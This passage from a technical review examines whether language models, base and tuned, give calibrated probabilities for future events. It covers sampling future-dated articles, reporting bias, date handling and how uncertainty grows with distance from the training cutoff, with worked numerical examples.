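The trouble lies in the reward, then, and reinforcement learning can also improve calibration. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training an already tuned model on forecasting questions lowered its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.103 in a test without search or market prices. (A later section covers training on forecasts.)

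Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same log score as pretraining, so under this theory it should harm calibration less. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. That fits the theory, but Luo and colleagues' supervised version of Llama was overconfident too. *BaseCal* (2026) also found that every tuning method it tested on the open model Olmo 2 worsened calibration on questions with free-form answers. The studies use different models and ways of measuring confidence, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

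Researchers also disagree about how much tuning harms calibration. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024) tested Llama-3.1-70B before and after tuning and found that calibration deteriorated much less than earlier work had suggested, except on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It also tested how well a model's uncertainty identifies the answers it should decline to give. Tuning left this ability about the same or improved it when the uncertainty measure was task-specific, but worsened it when the measure used token probabilities. The effect of tuning may therefore depend on how uncertainty is measured.

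The chat format also affects a tuned model's confidence. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, a tuned model is significantly more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer presented as the user's. If researchers give the base model plain text and the tuned model a conversation, some of the gap between them may come from the format.

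BaseCal and Luo et al. both use the base model's probabilities to correct the tuned model's confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this idea on five pairs of Qwen3 models, using questions with known answers. The base models' probabilities were a poorer guide than how consistently the tuned model gave the same answer.

### From the next token to a future event

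Even if a base model's token probabilities are calibrated on text like its training data, several more steps are needed before anyone can rely on its forecasts.

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, so a model with calibrated token probabilities also gives calibrated answers. For longer answers, Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the model must also be able to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up at each answer. In more than 650 experiments on mathematics and trivia, nearly all base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence.

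The pattern did not hold on mathematics when models reasoned step by step, because a model usually can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. On school arithmetic problems, the base models' most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples, so the models looked underconfident. This matters for forecasting because researchers often ask the model to reason before it gives a probability.

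The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining has also removed the easily corrected errors on each set of test questions, which is plausible for trivia. But no outcome from after the cutoff contributed to the training loss, so pretraining could not correct errors about those events.

If central banks cut rates at 20% of their meetings during the years covered by the training text and at 50% in the year after, a model that gives every meeting a 20% chance of a cut would be perfectly calibrated on the earlier years and 30 percentage points too low on the later one. Its token probabilities on old text would not have revealed the problem.

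Base models get little practice at predicting events whose outcomes they can't know, because developers usually mix documents from different years during training. When a model learns to predict the next word of an article from the eve of an election, it may already have learned the result from other articles. Testing it on unseen documents from the same years doesn't measure how well it predicts unknown outcomes, because its training data may report what happened.

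Base models could still forecast reasonably well, because some patterns, such as how often incumbents win, may well continue after the cutoff. Experiments are needed to determine whether their calibration carries over too.

The closest evidence comes from outcomes that are uncertain but not in the future. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) used US Census data to test predictions of outcomes that couldn't be determined from the information in the prompt. When answering in multiple-choice form, both base and tuned models were widely miscalibrated, with base models too uncertain and tuned models overconfident.

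This weakens the idea that base models are calibrated in general. On an exam question, a probability of 70% reflects gaps in the model's knowledge. A prediction about a person or an event must also account for uncertainty that no amount of knowledge can remove, and the base models overestimated that uncertainty here.

Suppose a base model continues the sentence "The chance of a rate cut is" with "70%". The model learned in pretraining to predict what a writer would put there. If events that writers put at 70% happen only 55% of the time, a model that imitates those writers perfectly will be overconfident by 15 points, even though its probability for the token "70" may be exactly right as a prediction of the text.

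Tuned models may be better calibrated when they state a probability in a chat than when it is read from their multiple-choice answers. The census study found a substantial improvement from asking in a chat. Some information about the models' uncertainty was therefore still available in what they wrote, and a researcher who looked only at the answer letters would have wrongly concluded that tuning had destroyed it.

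### Why did the Metaculus bots stay near 50%?

In an early Metaculus bot tournament, the professional forecasters were willing to give probabilities below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. Gwern Branwen suggested that this looked like a loss of calibration from tuning, and that base models such as the original GPT-3 models or Llama-3-405B should do better. Metaculus replied that it was still reviewing the winners' documentation and hadn't yet found anyone who used a base model. The tournament therefore offered no comparison between base and tuned models.

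An earlier online discussion of GPT-4's forecasts includes a reason not to expect base models to do better at this task. A base model's calibration on text is a reason to trust forecasts that researchers make by writing the beginning of a story about the situation, sampling many continuations, and counting how many include the event (the next section covers such methods). The bots wrote down a percentage instead, and it isn't obvious why a base model's percentages should be calibrated.

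Even the sampling procedure requires the details in the prompt to be representative and the training text not to favour certain outcomes. News text partly fails the second requirement because it is biased towards events that happened.

The argument about sampling is the stronger of the two, but it doesn't rule out Gwern's explanation. Tuning could have made the bots' written numbers too cautious even if a base model's numbers would have been no better.

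The bunching is weak evidence of miscalibration because a forecaster with less information should stay closer to the base rate. If the bots had less information than the professionals, their forecasts near 50% might have been well calibrated, and only a reliability curve could show whether they were.

The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because tuning made models overconfident in the tests on exam questions, which would move forecasts away from 50%. The five tuned models in Nel's Kalshi study were overconfident as well. If tuning did push the bots' forecasts towards 50%, the effect was different from the one described in the GPT-4 report, so that report doesn't explain the bots' caution.

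### Base and tuned models on the same forecasting questions

No one seems to have published reliability curves for a base model and its tuned version on the same post-cutoff questions. Apart from a Llama 3.1 experiment covered in the section on distance from the cutoff, the closest work is a small comparison in *FOReCAst* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025). It tests two generations of the open model OLMo on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Models with later cutoffs are tested on fewer questions, so the test apparently uses only questions from after each model's cutoff.

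| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Modified Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 188 | 21% | 0.82 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 188 | 65% | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 145 | 51% | 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 145 | 59% | 0.41 |

Lower scores are better, so tuning seems to have helped, contrary to the common claim. But these scores can't establish whether the forecasts were calibrated.

The modified Brier score compares the model's confidence with a target based on the Metaculus crowd's final forecast, instead of with the outcome. If the crowd gave probability *P* to the answer that turned out to be correct, the target is

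σ((ln *P* − ln 0.5) / ln 2), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*).

When the crowd was certain and right, *P* is 1 but the target is only 0.73, so a model that was also certain and right would be penalized for overconfidence.

The score of 0.82 is hard to explain with this formula. Even a model that was always 100% confident could average 0.82 only if the crowd had typically given the correct answer a probability of about 10% or less just before the question resolved. Such a crowd would be extremely inaccurate, so the published scores may not follow the published formula.

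OLMo-7B's accuracy of 21% is strange too, since random guessing would get about 50%. The model may have had trouble with the answer format, and the tuned versions received an extra line of instruction that could have helped them with it. If so, the improvement from 0.82 to 0.38 would be weak evidence of how well either model predicts future events.

The OLMo-2 pair mostly avoids this problem, but the base and tuned versions' scores differ by only 0.03. The method of measuring confidence affects the score far more. Yuan and colleagues took ten outputs for each question and kept the most confident one, which tends to favour overconfident answers. When they combined Llama-7B's outputs in five different ways, its score ranged from 0.29 to 0.62. They also asked models for written probabilities, but most gave too few meaningful numbers or were inconsistent.

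Yuan and colleagues caution that the gains from tuning may not be statistically robust. The 145 questions would also be too few for a useful reliability curve.

### The comparison that would settle it

A decisive test would use an open model whose developer has released the base weights and a checkpoint from each stage of tuning. Researchers could then see whether calibration changes after supervised training, preference optimization or reinforcement learning. Comparing a base model from one family with a chat model from another wouldn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the models would also differ in the information they learned in pretraining.

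Every version should answer the same questions. These should be written before the outcomes are known and open after the last version's release. Opening after the base model's cutoff isn't enough, because the tuning data may contain later news. Each prompt should give the as-of date and the deadline, and no model should have search, so that they all work from the same information.

Researchers also need to measure probabilities the same way for every version. For each one, they could record the relative likelihoods of "Yes" and "No", the share of sampled answers that are "yes", and a written percentage. They could give all versions the same solved examples in plain text, then test the tuned versions again in their usual chat format to separate the effects of tuning from those of the format.

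Testing several wordings of each question would also help. *Mapping from Meaning* found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than its base version, so a single wording could make the tuned model look better or worse than it usually is.

The results should include reliability curves for the probability of "yes" and Murphy's calibration and discrimination terms. Researchers could also fit a scaling constant for each version on one set of questions and test it on another. If scaling repaired the tuned model's curve, tuning would have changed how extreme the model's probabilities are more than how well they separate likely events from unlikely ones. If the tuned model's "Yes" and "No" likelihoods were overconfident but its written percentages were calibrated, the advice to go back to the base model would be wrong for anyone who asks for a written percentage.

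Comparing the calibration of a base model and its tuned version would take thousands of questions. Suppose events the base model gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, while those the tuned model gives a 70% chance happen 60% of the time. With 15 independent events per bin, the difference between the two observed frequencies has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so the ten-point gap would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 400 per bin, the standard error falls to about 3.4 points and the gap would be clear. Ten bins of that size would require 4,000 independent questions.

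## Event probabilities from the likelihood of future-dated text

If base models are good at predicting text, researchers could have them write about the future and check whether an event happens in that text, instead of asking for a percentage. Commenters in the online discussion of GPT-4's forecasts, described in the last section, favour this approach. Researchers can get a probability from the model's next-token probabilities, from the relative likelihoods of rival headlines, or from the share of sampled articles in which the event happens.

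Take one question throughout: will dockworkers at a large port go on strike in September 2026? The model's training data ends in March 2026. (All the numbers about the strike are invented.)

### "Yes" or "No" as the next token

The researcher writes out the question, adds "Answer:", and reads off the model's probabilities for the next token. Spellings such as "Yes" and "yes" count together. As in the first section's example,

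P(strike) = P("Yes") / [P("Yes") + P("No")].

This is cheap, because the model processes each question only once. The planted-leak experiment on twin models, described earlier, used this method.

The main error comes from competing wordings. Suppose the model gives 0.10 to "Yes", 0.20 to "No", 0.05 to "Likely" and 0.30 to "Unlikely". The formula gives 33%, but counting "Likely" as a yes and "Unlikely" as a no lowers this to 23%. Some answers can't be sorted by their first token. For example, "Probably" may begin "Probably not".

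A less obvious error arises because people who answer such a question before the event are giving an opinion. If every informed writer puts the chance of a strike at 20%, nearly all of them will write "No" when they have only one word. A model that predicts their answers perfectly will give "Yes" a probability close to zero. To estimate the probability of the event itself, the researcher needs text dated after the event, by someone who knows the outcome.

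### Rival headlines under a future date

Here the researcher gives the model the header of a newspaper article dated 30 September 2026 and computes the likelihood of two headlines, one for each outcome. A headline's likelihood is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the header and the tokens before it. If headline A reports a strike and headline B reports that there was none,

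P(strike) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)].

The main error comes from length, because every additional token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1. If headline A, about the strike, has three tokens, headline B has six, and each token has a probability of 0.2, then P(A) is 0.008 and P(B) is 0.000064. The formula therefore gives the strike a 99% chance just because its headline is shorter.

Averaging over the tokens would give the two headlines equal scores, which is wrong because the long headline is a less likely string. A correct calculation would add up the probabilities of all the ways to report a settlement. A practical compromise is to compare headlines that differ in one word, such as "Dockworkers reject pay offer" and "Dockworkers accept pay offer". Even then, one phrase may be more common in newspapers for reasons unrelated to this port.

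Sentence likelihoods are also only a rough guide to what can happen. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) concludes that language models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. If so, the ratio of two headlines' likelihoods probably cannot distinguish a 20% chance from a 40% chance.

### Counting sampled articles

The third method avoids choosing a wording. The researcher has the model write, say, 400 articles under the same future-dated header. A person or a second model then marks whether the strike happened in each. If *k* of *n* articles report a strike,

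P(strike) = *k* / *n*.

The marking rule must specify a time window as well as an event, since an article dated 30 September may describe a strike that happened in August. Wang and colleagues define each probability question in SocietyBench with a window of days that ends on a set date.

The main error is sampling error. With a probability of 0.2, the standard error is 0.02 for 400 articles and 0.13 for ten. This error makes a calibrated model look overconfident, because some events get a high share of the articles by chance and happen less often than that share suggests. With *n* articles, it adds *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* to the Brier score on average. For ten articles and a probability of 0.2, this is 0.016, more than the calibration term of 0.012 that one study found for Claude Opus on Polymarket questions. More computing reduces sampling error, but getting more settled questions requires waiting.

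The articles must also be sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities. Many systems sample at a lower *temperature*, which favours the more likely tokens. If the outcome depended on a single choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, halving the temperature would raise the first probability to 0.84.

Estimating the probability of a rare event by counting takes a very large sample. If each sampled article has a 2% chance of mentioning a strike, 100 articles will contain no strike 13% of the time. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-2, a small base model, continues "Once upon a time" for 50 tokens. The word "Sorceress" appears with a probability of about 0.00006, or once in 16,000 attempts. Estimating that probability to within about 10% by counting would take about 1.6 million continuations.

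The paper instead samples from an altered model that produces the event often, then gives each sample an *importance weight*, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. On average, the weighted estimate equals the event's probability under the original model. This makes rare events easier to estimate, which could help with forecasts of disasters. But the paper's events are features of the text, such as a word or profanity, and it doesn't show that the model's probabilities match how often anything happens in the world.

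### A report is not an event

Even an exact count estimates how often articles report a strike. Suppose that the true chance of a strike is 0.2, that newspapers report 90% of strikes, and that they run a "strike averted" story in 10% of the cases where nothing happens. In 1,000 imagined Septembers:

| | Cases | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| No strike | 800 | 80 | 720 |

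Of the 260 reports, 180 (69%) describe a strike that took place. A model that imitated newspapers perfectly would write about a strike in 69% of its articles on the subject, and using that figure as a forecast would overestimate the probability of a strike by 49 percentage points.

The correction uses odds. Let *q* be the chance of the event, *s* the share of reports that say it happened, *r*₁ the reporting rate when it happens and *r*₀ the reporting rate when it doesn't. Then

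*s* / (1 − *s*) = [*q* / (1 − *q*)] × (*r*₁ / *r*₀),

so

*q* / (1 − *q*) = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × (*r*₀ / *r*₁).

Here the reported odds are 180/80 = 2.25, and 2.25 × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.25, which is a probability of 0.2.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters, but the answer is sensitive to it. The true ratio here is 9. A researcher who assumed 5 would get a probability of 31%, and one who assumed 20 would get 10%. The ratio must describe this kind of event in the model's training text. It must also be based on the number of articles, since a strike may produce hundreds of them and a quiet settlement only two. The formula also assumes that the reports are true and that newspapers' reporting habits stay the same after the cutoff.

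Researchers could estimate the ratio from a news archive by listing past disputes from an independent source, such as labour statistics, and counting the articles about each. Estimating it from articles the model generates about past years wouldn't work, because the model's training data may include the outcomes of those disputes.

If the ratio stayed at 9 for every question, the reliability curve would have a distinctive shape:

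| True chance | Share of reports that say it happened |
|---|---|
| 5% | 32% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 97% |

All the forecasts are too high, and the largest gaps are on unlikely events. Dividing the log odds by a constant, the remedy for overconfidence mentioned earlier, can't correct this because it leaves a forecast of 50% unchanged, when the true chance is 10%. Researchers would have to subtract a constant from the log odds instead (here ln 9, or about 2.2).

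A simpler way to avoid the bias is to choose events that are reported whatever the outcome. A central bank announces its decision whether or not it changes interest rates, and a league table includes the teams that lost. For such events, *r*₁ and *r*₀ are nearly equal, so the bias mostly disappears. Sampling text about scheduled events is therefore much more promising than sampling text about strikes, coups or resignations.

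Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The camera is the whole process that turns the world into training data. People write about some events, websites publish some of the writing, and a developer collects and filters some of the websites. A model can predict only what gets through this process. In an example they borrow, a thief takes a diamond from a vault and puts a screen in front of the camera. A system that predicts the footage will give the same output whether the diamond was stolen this way or never touched.

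The same applies to prompts. A prompt establishes that a certain text exists, not that its claims are true, and the model continues it in whatever way is likely given that text. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example of a prompt that introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid hits the Earth. The continuation will be set in a world where the asteroid hits, however unlikely that was. A header can bias the result less visibly. "Special report from the port" makes a dockworkers' strike more likely before the model generates any text, because newspapers rarely send reporters to cover routine work at a port.

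### The problem of the date

The headline and sampling methods both rely on a date later than that of any correctly dated article in the training data. A few articles may be misdated, like those dated as late as 2029 in the news collection behind *The Corroboration Illusion*. A model whose data stops in March could interpret a text dated 30 September 2026 as a real article from September, fiction, an article with a mistyped date, or a prompt made up to test the model.

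The share of sampled articles with a strike is an average over these possibilities, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose the model treats the header as genuine half of the time and as fiction 30% of the time, and otherwise treats it as an old article with the wrong date. If the strike happens in 20% of the genuine articles, 60% of the fictional ones and 10% of the old ones, the total is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.30.

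A forecast that was right for real articles has become too high by ten points. The researcher sees only the 30%.

Hubinger and colleagues' best guess in 2023 was that a model given a future date mostly describes an alternative present, in which somebody has written an article with that date on it, rather than predicting the future. Their evidence is informal. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the time of its training rather than the date in the prompt. They also asked text-davinci-002, an older tuned OpenAI model, whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date.

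The model's answers were erratic, though. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a story about snow in New York in July, and one about the Democrats' success in midterm elections in years without midterms. This suggests that the model made little use of dates in general, so its answers are weak evidence about how it treats future dates. Hubinger and colleagues say that they only weakly believe the fiction explanation. They had also planned to include an example in which a future date improved the model's writing, but removed it after further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

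A model might handle future dates sensibly for three reasons. Its training data covers many years, so an article dated slightly later isn't strange. Developers often tune a model on text from after its main cutoff. And the model can't determine exactly when its data collection stopped. These reasons apply more strongly to dates shortly after the cutoff than to dates many years away.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest two remedies. Developers could train the model on text in order of date, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. The weakness is that it would mostly practise predicting a very short way ahead. Or they could insert labels with each document's true date and web address, and never mislabel a document in training, so that the labels stay trustworthy. (The next section covers models trained with dates.)

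*Taking LLMs Seriously as Language Models*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, also discusses labelling. In its example, a user asks ChatGPT for news articles from 2030. The result could be a real extrapolation, science fiction, or whatever the chatbot's tuning taught it to treat as helpful, and the user can't tell which. The essay proposes training a model on explicit labels such as "media type: news article" and "publication date: 2030", which should at least make science fiction less likely. It acknowledges that the model would still have seen nothing from 2030, so nobody would know for certain what its output was based on.

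The essay argues that ordinary prompts can't substitute for consistent labels, because a base model's output also depends on a header's format and on what the header leaves out. If most documents with a named author are academic papers, adding an author's name could make the "news" read like a paper.

The essay also proposes training the model so that its probability of a text given a date agrees with its probability of a date given a text. By Bayes' rule,

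P(date | text) = P(text | date) × P(date) / P(text).

A researcher could check sampled articles by generating them under a date in 2030, removing the date, and having the model estimate it. If most of the probability fell on 2025, the model had written about the present and only changed the date. Articles with few clues to their date would fit many years, so the check would have to use the whole distribution over dates, for many articles. Passing it wouldn't prove that the forecasts were good, since consistent science fiction would pass too. The essay reports no experiments.

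### What the experiments used

Few researchers have tried anything like these methods on events after the cutoff. Among the closest experiments, *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) combines numbers the model states with token likelihoods. *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) counts how often each outcome occurs in sampled stories. *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) trains a model to predict the wording of the next year's research papers.

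| Study | Model | What it measured | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soru and Marshall | GPT-4o (tuned) | Brier score on 72 forecasts | Plots, but no ECE |
| Pham and Cunningham | ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 (tuned) | Share of 100 answers that were right | None |
| Li and Flanigan | GPT-2 (base, then trained on abstracts) | Likelihood of later text | None |

Only one of these papers starts from a base model, and it doesn't forecast events. The only paper that plots calibration doesn't use future-dated text. The argument for sampling from base models therefore remains almost untested.

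### Weighting the numbers a model might write

Soru and Marshall's method is a relative of the yes-or-no method. When GPT-4o is about to write a probability, it assigns some likelihood to each number it could write. Instead of taking the top number, they average all of them:

*P* = sum of (likelihood × number) / sum of likelihoods.

If the model gives 0.5 to "60", 0.3 to "70" and 0.1 to "80", the weighted average is (30 + 21 + 8) / 0.9, or about 66%. The spread of the numbers, computed with the same weights, serves as a measure of uncertainty. This method avoids the problem of competing wordings, because every number contributes to the average. But it still averages stated probabilities, so if GPT-4o tends to write numbers that are too high, the average will also be too high.

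In February 2024 their system wrote 150 forecasts on 15 topics, based on trends from about 45,000 recent articles. In October they checked which events had happened, and removed forecasts of events that had already happened when the system wrote them. They used half of the remaining forecasts to fit a correction that mapped the model's numbers to the outcomes, and tested it on the other 72. The Brier score was 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone.

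OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the probabilities are more than two months newer than the forecasts, and this is not a live test. The system also searches for news before it estimates a probability, and Soru and Marshall describe no date limit on that search. Some of the events may already have happened, or become much more likely, when the system estimated their probabilities.

The score is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the base rate. If about a quarter or three quarters of the events happened, a constant forecast of the base rate would also score 0.186. The fitted correction could have learned that rate from the first half of the data. The full system also used news, trends and the correction, so its advantage over plain GPT-4o can't be attributed to the weighting.

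In their calibration plots, events with higher forecasts happened more often, and this relationship was stronger for the full system than for GPT-4o alone. With 72 forecasts, ten bins would hold about seven each, too few to tell whether events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. They also find that the system underestimated the probability of events about climate change and overestimated it for events about energy, but each topic has only about five test questions.

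### Stories set in the future

Pham and Cunningham tested ChatGPT between April and June 2023, when its stated cutoff was September 2021. They asked about 2022 in two ways. The direct prompt listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked who was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants ran each prompt 50 times.

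| Award and actual winner | ChatGPT-4, direct | ChatGPT-4, story | ChatGPT-3.5, story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Actor: Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% | 2% |
| Actor: Will Smith | 19% | 97% | 80% |
| Supporting Actress: Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% | 73% |
| Actress: Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% | At most 31% |
| Picture: *CODA* | 2% | 18% | 0% |

ChatGPT named the winner much more often in stories than in direct answers, but partly because it often refused to answer the direct question or named several people. For Best Actor, only about 26 of 100 direct answers gave a single name, and 19 of those named Will Smith. Counting only single-name answers therefore raises the direct figure from 19% to 73%, compared with 97% in the stories. For Best Actress, the same adjustment raises the direct figure from 13% to 22%, compared with 42% in the stories.

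Pham and Cunningham don't test whether these shares behave like probabilities, but their results allow a rough check. In the four acting categories, ChatGPT-3.5's favourites won in 83%, 80%, 73% and 69% of its stories, an average of 76%. Two of the four won in reality. ChatGPT-4's favourites won in 42% to 100% of its stories, and all four won in reality. Eight results from one ceremony are too few to establish a reliability curve, but ChatGPT-3.5's 83% share for an actor who lost is a reason not to treat agreement between stories as confidence.

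The 100% for Kotsur is also suspicious. In September 2021 nobody had voted, and the earlier ceremonies that usually predict the Oscars hadn't taken place. Even with a 90% chance of winning, he should have lost in about ten of the stories. Tuning may have narrowed the range of stories. *Taking LLMs Seriously as Language Models* reports that Claude repeatedly returns the same five story ideas, and if something similar happened here, the count would greatly exaggerate a modest preference.

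Leakage is the other possible explanation. The prompts contain information from after the cutoff, because the Academy announced the nominees in February 2022. To check for further leakage, Pham and Cunningham asked ChatGPT about things that earlier text couldn't reveal, such as lottery numbers and the winner of a college basketball tournament, and it failed on all of them. This is some evidence against further leakage, but the Oscars received far more coverage than lottery numbers, and a model can learn one fact without another. The poor result for *CODA* is better evidence, because a model trained on coverage of the ceremony would probably have learned the Best Picture winner too.

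They also asked ChatGPT-4 for a speech in which Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, looks back from October 2022 and lists each month's inflation rate. The speeches give a range of values for each month, so this is close to a test of calibration. In a calibrated set, the true rate would fall outside the middle 90% of values about one month in ten. Here it was an outlier in eight months, though those months aren't independent, because a single surge in inflation drove all of them. Mentioning Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the prompt should have helped, but it made the estimates lower and less accurate.

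ChatGPT-4's predictions also depended on the speaker in the prompt. When an unnamed economics professor gave the figures, the model's range included the true inflation rate in only four months. Changing the speaker doesn't change the economy, so at least one of the two distributions must misrepresent what the model had learned about inflation.

Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, a revision of the same paper, report poorer accuracy for events outside the training window, with stories still ahead of direct questions. ("Base" in the title doesn't mean a base model. ChatGPT is tuned.)

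Researchers can also use a story to get a stated probability. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) includes a prompt for a film script set the day after a question resolves, in which two famous forecasters discuss what their models had predicted. The prompt specifies that the models are never wrong and that a "yes" must come with a number above 50%. These instructions are poorly suited to calibration, because a calibrated forecaster who gives many events 70% will be on the wrong side of 50% for three in ten of them. Forecasters who are never wrong can be calibrated only if their numbers are close to 0 or 100%.

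### Predicting next year's text

Li and Flanigan avoid the strange date by training a model to predict later text. Their *future language model* assigns each word a probability based on the words before it and all the documents from earlier years. They started from GPT-2, trained it on 37,816 abstracts of language-processing papers from 2003 to 2019, tuned its settings on abstracts from 2020, and tested it on 5,529 abstracts from 2021.

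The simplest version tracks how often each word appeared in recent years, predicts next year's trend, and raises or lowers the word's probability to match. "Pretrain", for example, became much more common after 2018. The best version also uses context to decide when to apply the adjustment, because the trend alone can put fashionable terms in parts of an abstract where they make no sense.

They measured *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the average log score per token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On the 2021 abstracts, ordinary GPT-2 trained on the whole collection scored 22.76. Training only on the latest three years improved this to 21.06. The best future language model reached 19.81, which means it gave the actual tokens about 15% more probability, on average, than the ordinary model did.

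That is good evidence that trends in past text can improve the probabilities of later text. The log score is proper, so exaggeration alone couldn't have produced the gain. But perplexity measures calibration and discrimination together, and most tokens in an abstract are barely affected by what changed in 2021.

The same data could support a real calibration test. Researchers could have the model write thousands of abstracts for 2021 and use them to estimate the chance that a term would appear in more than a set share of the real ones, such as 5%. Doing this for many terms over several years would give a reliability curve. There would be no reporting bias, because the event is the appearance of the term in the abstracts themselves.

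## How uncertainty should grow with distance from the cutoff

Li and Flanigan's model predicted text only one year past its training data. People ask models about events much further away, and a calibrated model's answers should usually become less confident as the distance grows. How much confidence should fall depends on the kind of distance and on the question.

### Two kinds of distance

Suppose a model's training data ends in March 2025, and someone asks it who will be British prime minister on 1 April 2027. Whether they ask on 1 April 2025 or on 1 March 2027, the event is two years past the cutoff, and a model without search has the same information. In April 2025, almost all of that distance is horizon (the time from the question to the event), and nobody else knows much more than the model does. In March 2027, nearly all of it is staleness (the time from the cutoff to the question),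 and anyone who reads a newspaper knows of roughly two years of political news that the model has missed.

Search or further training can make up for staleness. Neither can shorten the horizon, because the missing information doesn't exist yet.

A chart of a model's scores against time since the cutoff often mixes staleness with horizon. It mostly reflects staleness if researchers ask about each month's events just before they happen, and horizon if they ask all the questions on one day and wait for the deadlines to pass.

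### What happens to calibrated forecasts as information runs out

Take a calibrated forecaster, and let *p* be her forecast for an event and *b* the base rate of the whole question set. Among the events she puts at *p*, a share *p* happen, so the variance of the outcomes within that group is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of all the outcomes is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them:

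*b*(1 − *b*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*.

The left-hand side is the outcome variance from Murphy's decomposition. On the right, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is her expected Brier score, and the variance of *p* is Murphy's discrimination term.

If the forecaster loses some of her information, she can no longer tell some cases apart, so her new forecast has to be the average of the forecasts she would have made in each of them. Averaging pulls forecasts towards the base rate *b*, which lowers their variance. Her Brier score and the variance of her forecasts must still add up to *b*(1 − *b*), so her Brier score rises by exactly as much as the variance falls.

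With a base rate of 0.5 and forecasts split evenly between a high value and a low one:

| Information | Calibrated forecasts | Variance of *p* | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Older | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 70% |
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |

Her calibration error is zero in every row. A worse Brier score at a greater distance is therefore no sign of worse calibration.

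Suppose someone else loses the same information but keeps answering 0.9 and 0.1. With the older information, he is right 70% of the time, as she is, but his Brier score is 0.25 while hers is 0.21, and his ECE is 0.20. With no information at all, his Brier score is 0.41 and his ECE is 0.40. A study that reports only accuracy would not show the difference between these two people.

### An office-holder and a share index

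Suppose an office-holder's hazard of leaving is 0.2 per year, meaning that the chance of leaving in any short period is 0.2 times the period's length in years. The probability of still being in office after *t* years is then e^(−0.2*t*). That gives 0.90 after six months and 0.67 after two years.

Time in the formula is measured from the date of the forecaster's last information. If a model's information is six months old and the deadline is eighteen months away, the total is two years and the calibrated answer is 0.67. A forecaster who reads the news will know whether the person is still in office. If so (a 90% chance), she answers e^(−0.3) = 0.74. If not, she answers 0, ignoring the chance of a return. Her average answer is 0.90 × 0.74 = 0.67, the same as the model's. Over many such offices both are perfectly calibrated, but her expected Brier score is 0.17 and the model's is 0.22.

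The Brier score doesn't always rise with the horizon. After ten years only 14% of office-holders remain in office, and a calibrated forecaster's expected score falls back to 0.12 because most of the answers are "no". Both the base rate and the forecaster's information change with the horizon, so researchers need a separate base-rate comparison at each horizon.

Suppose a share index is as likely to rise as to fall, and its daily changes are independent with a standard deviation of 1%. After *n* trading days, the standard deviation of the total change is about √*n*%, so quadrupling the distance only doubles the spread. After 25 days the spread is 5%, and the index has a 16% chance of being more than 5% above where it started. After 100 days the spread is 10% and the chance is 31%. This chance keeps rising towards 50% with distance, whereas the office-holder's chance of still being in office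 falls.

Whether old information adds uncertainty also depends on how the question is worded. The probability that the index will be more than 5% above *today's* level in 25 days is 16%, however old the model's information is. But if the question is whether the index will be above 105, and its last level in the training data was 100, each day since then adds as much uncertainty as each day still to come.

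### When the model doesn't know today's date

A model without a date in its prompt may treat its cutoff as the present. Its uncertainty then accounts for the forecast horizon but not for the time that has passed since the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff was eighteen months ago, and someone asks who will hold the office six months from now. If the model counts only those six months, it gives 90% to the last officeholder in its training data. The right figure is 67%, because two years will have passed since the cutoff. A model that makes this mistake across many offices is overconfident by 23 percentage points, even if its hazard estimate is exactly right. In the index example, a model that is 75 trading days out of date and forecasts 25 days ahead gives 16% to events that happen 31% of the time.

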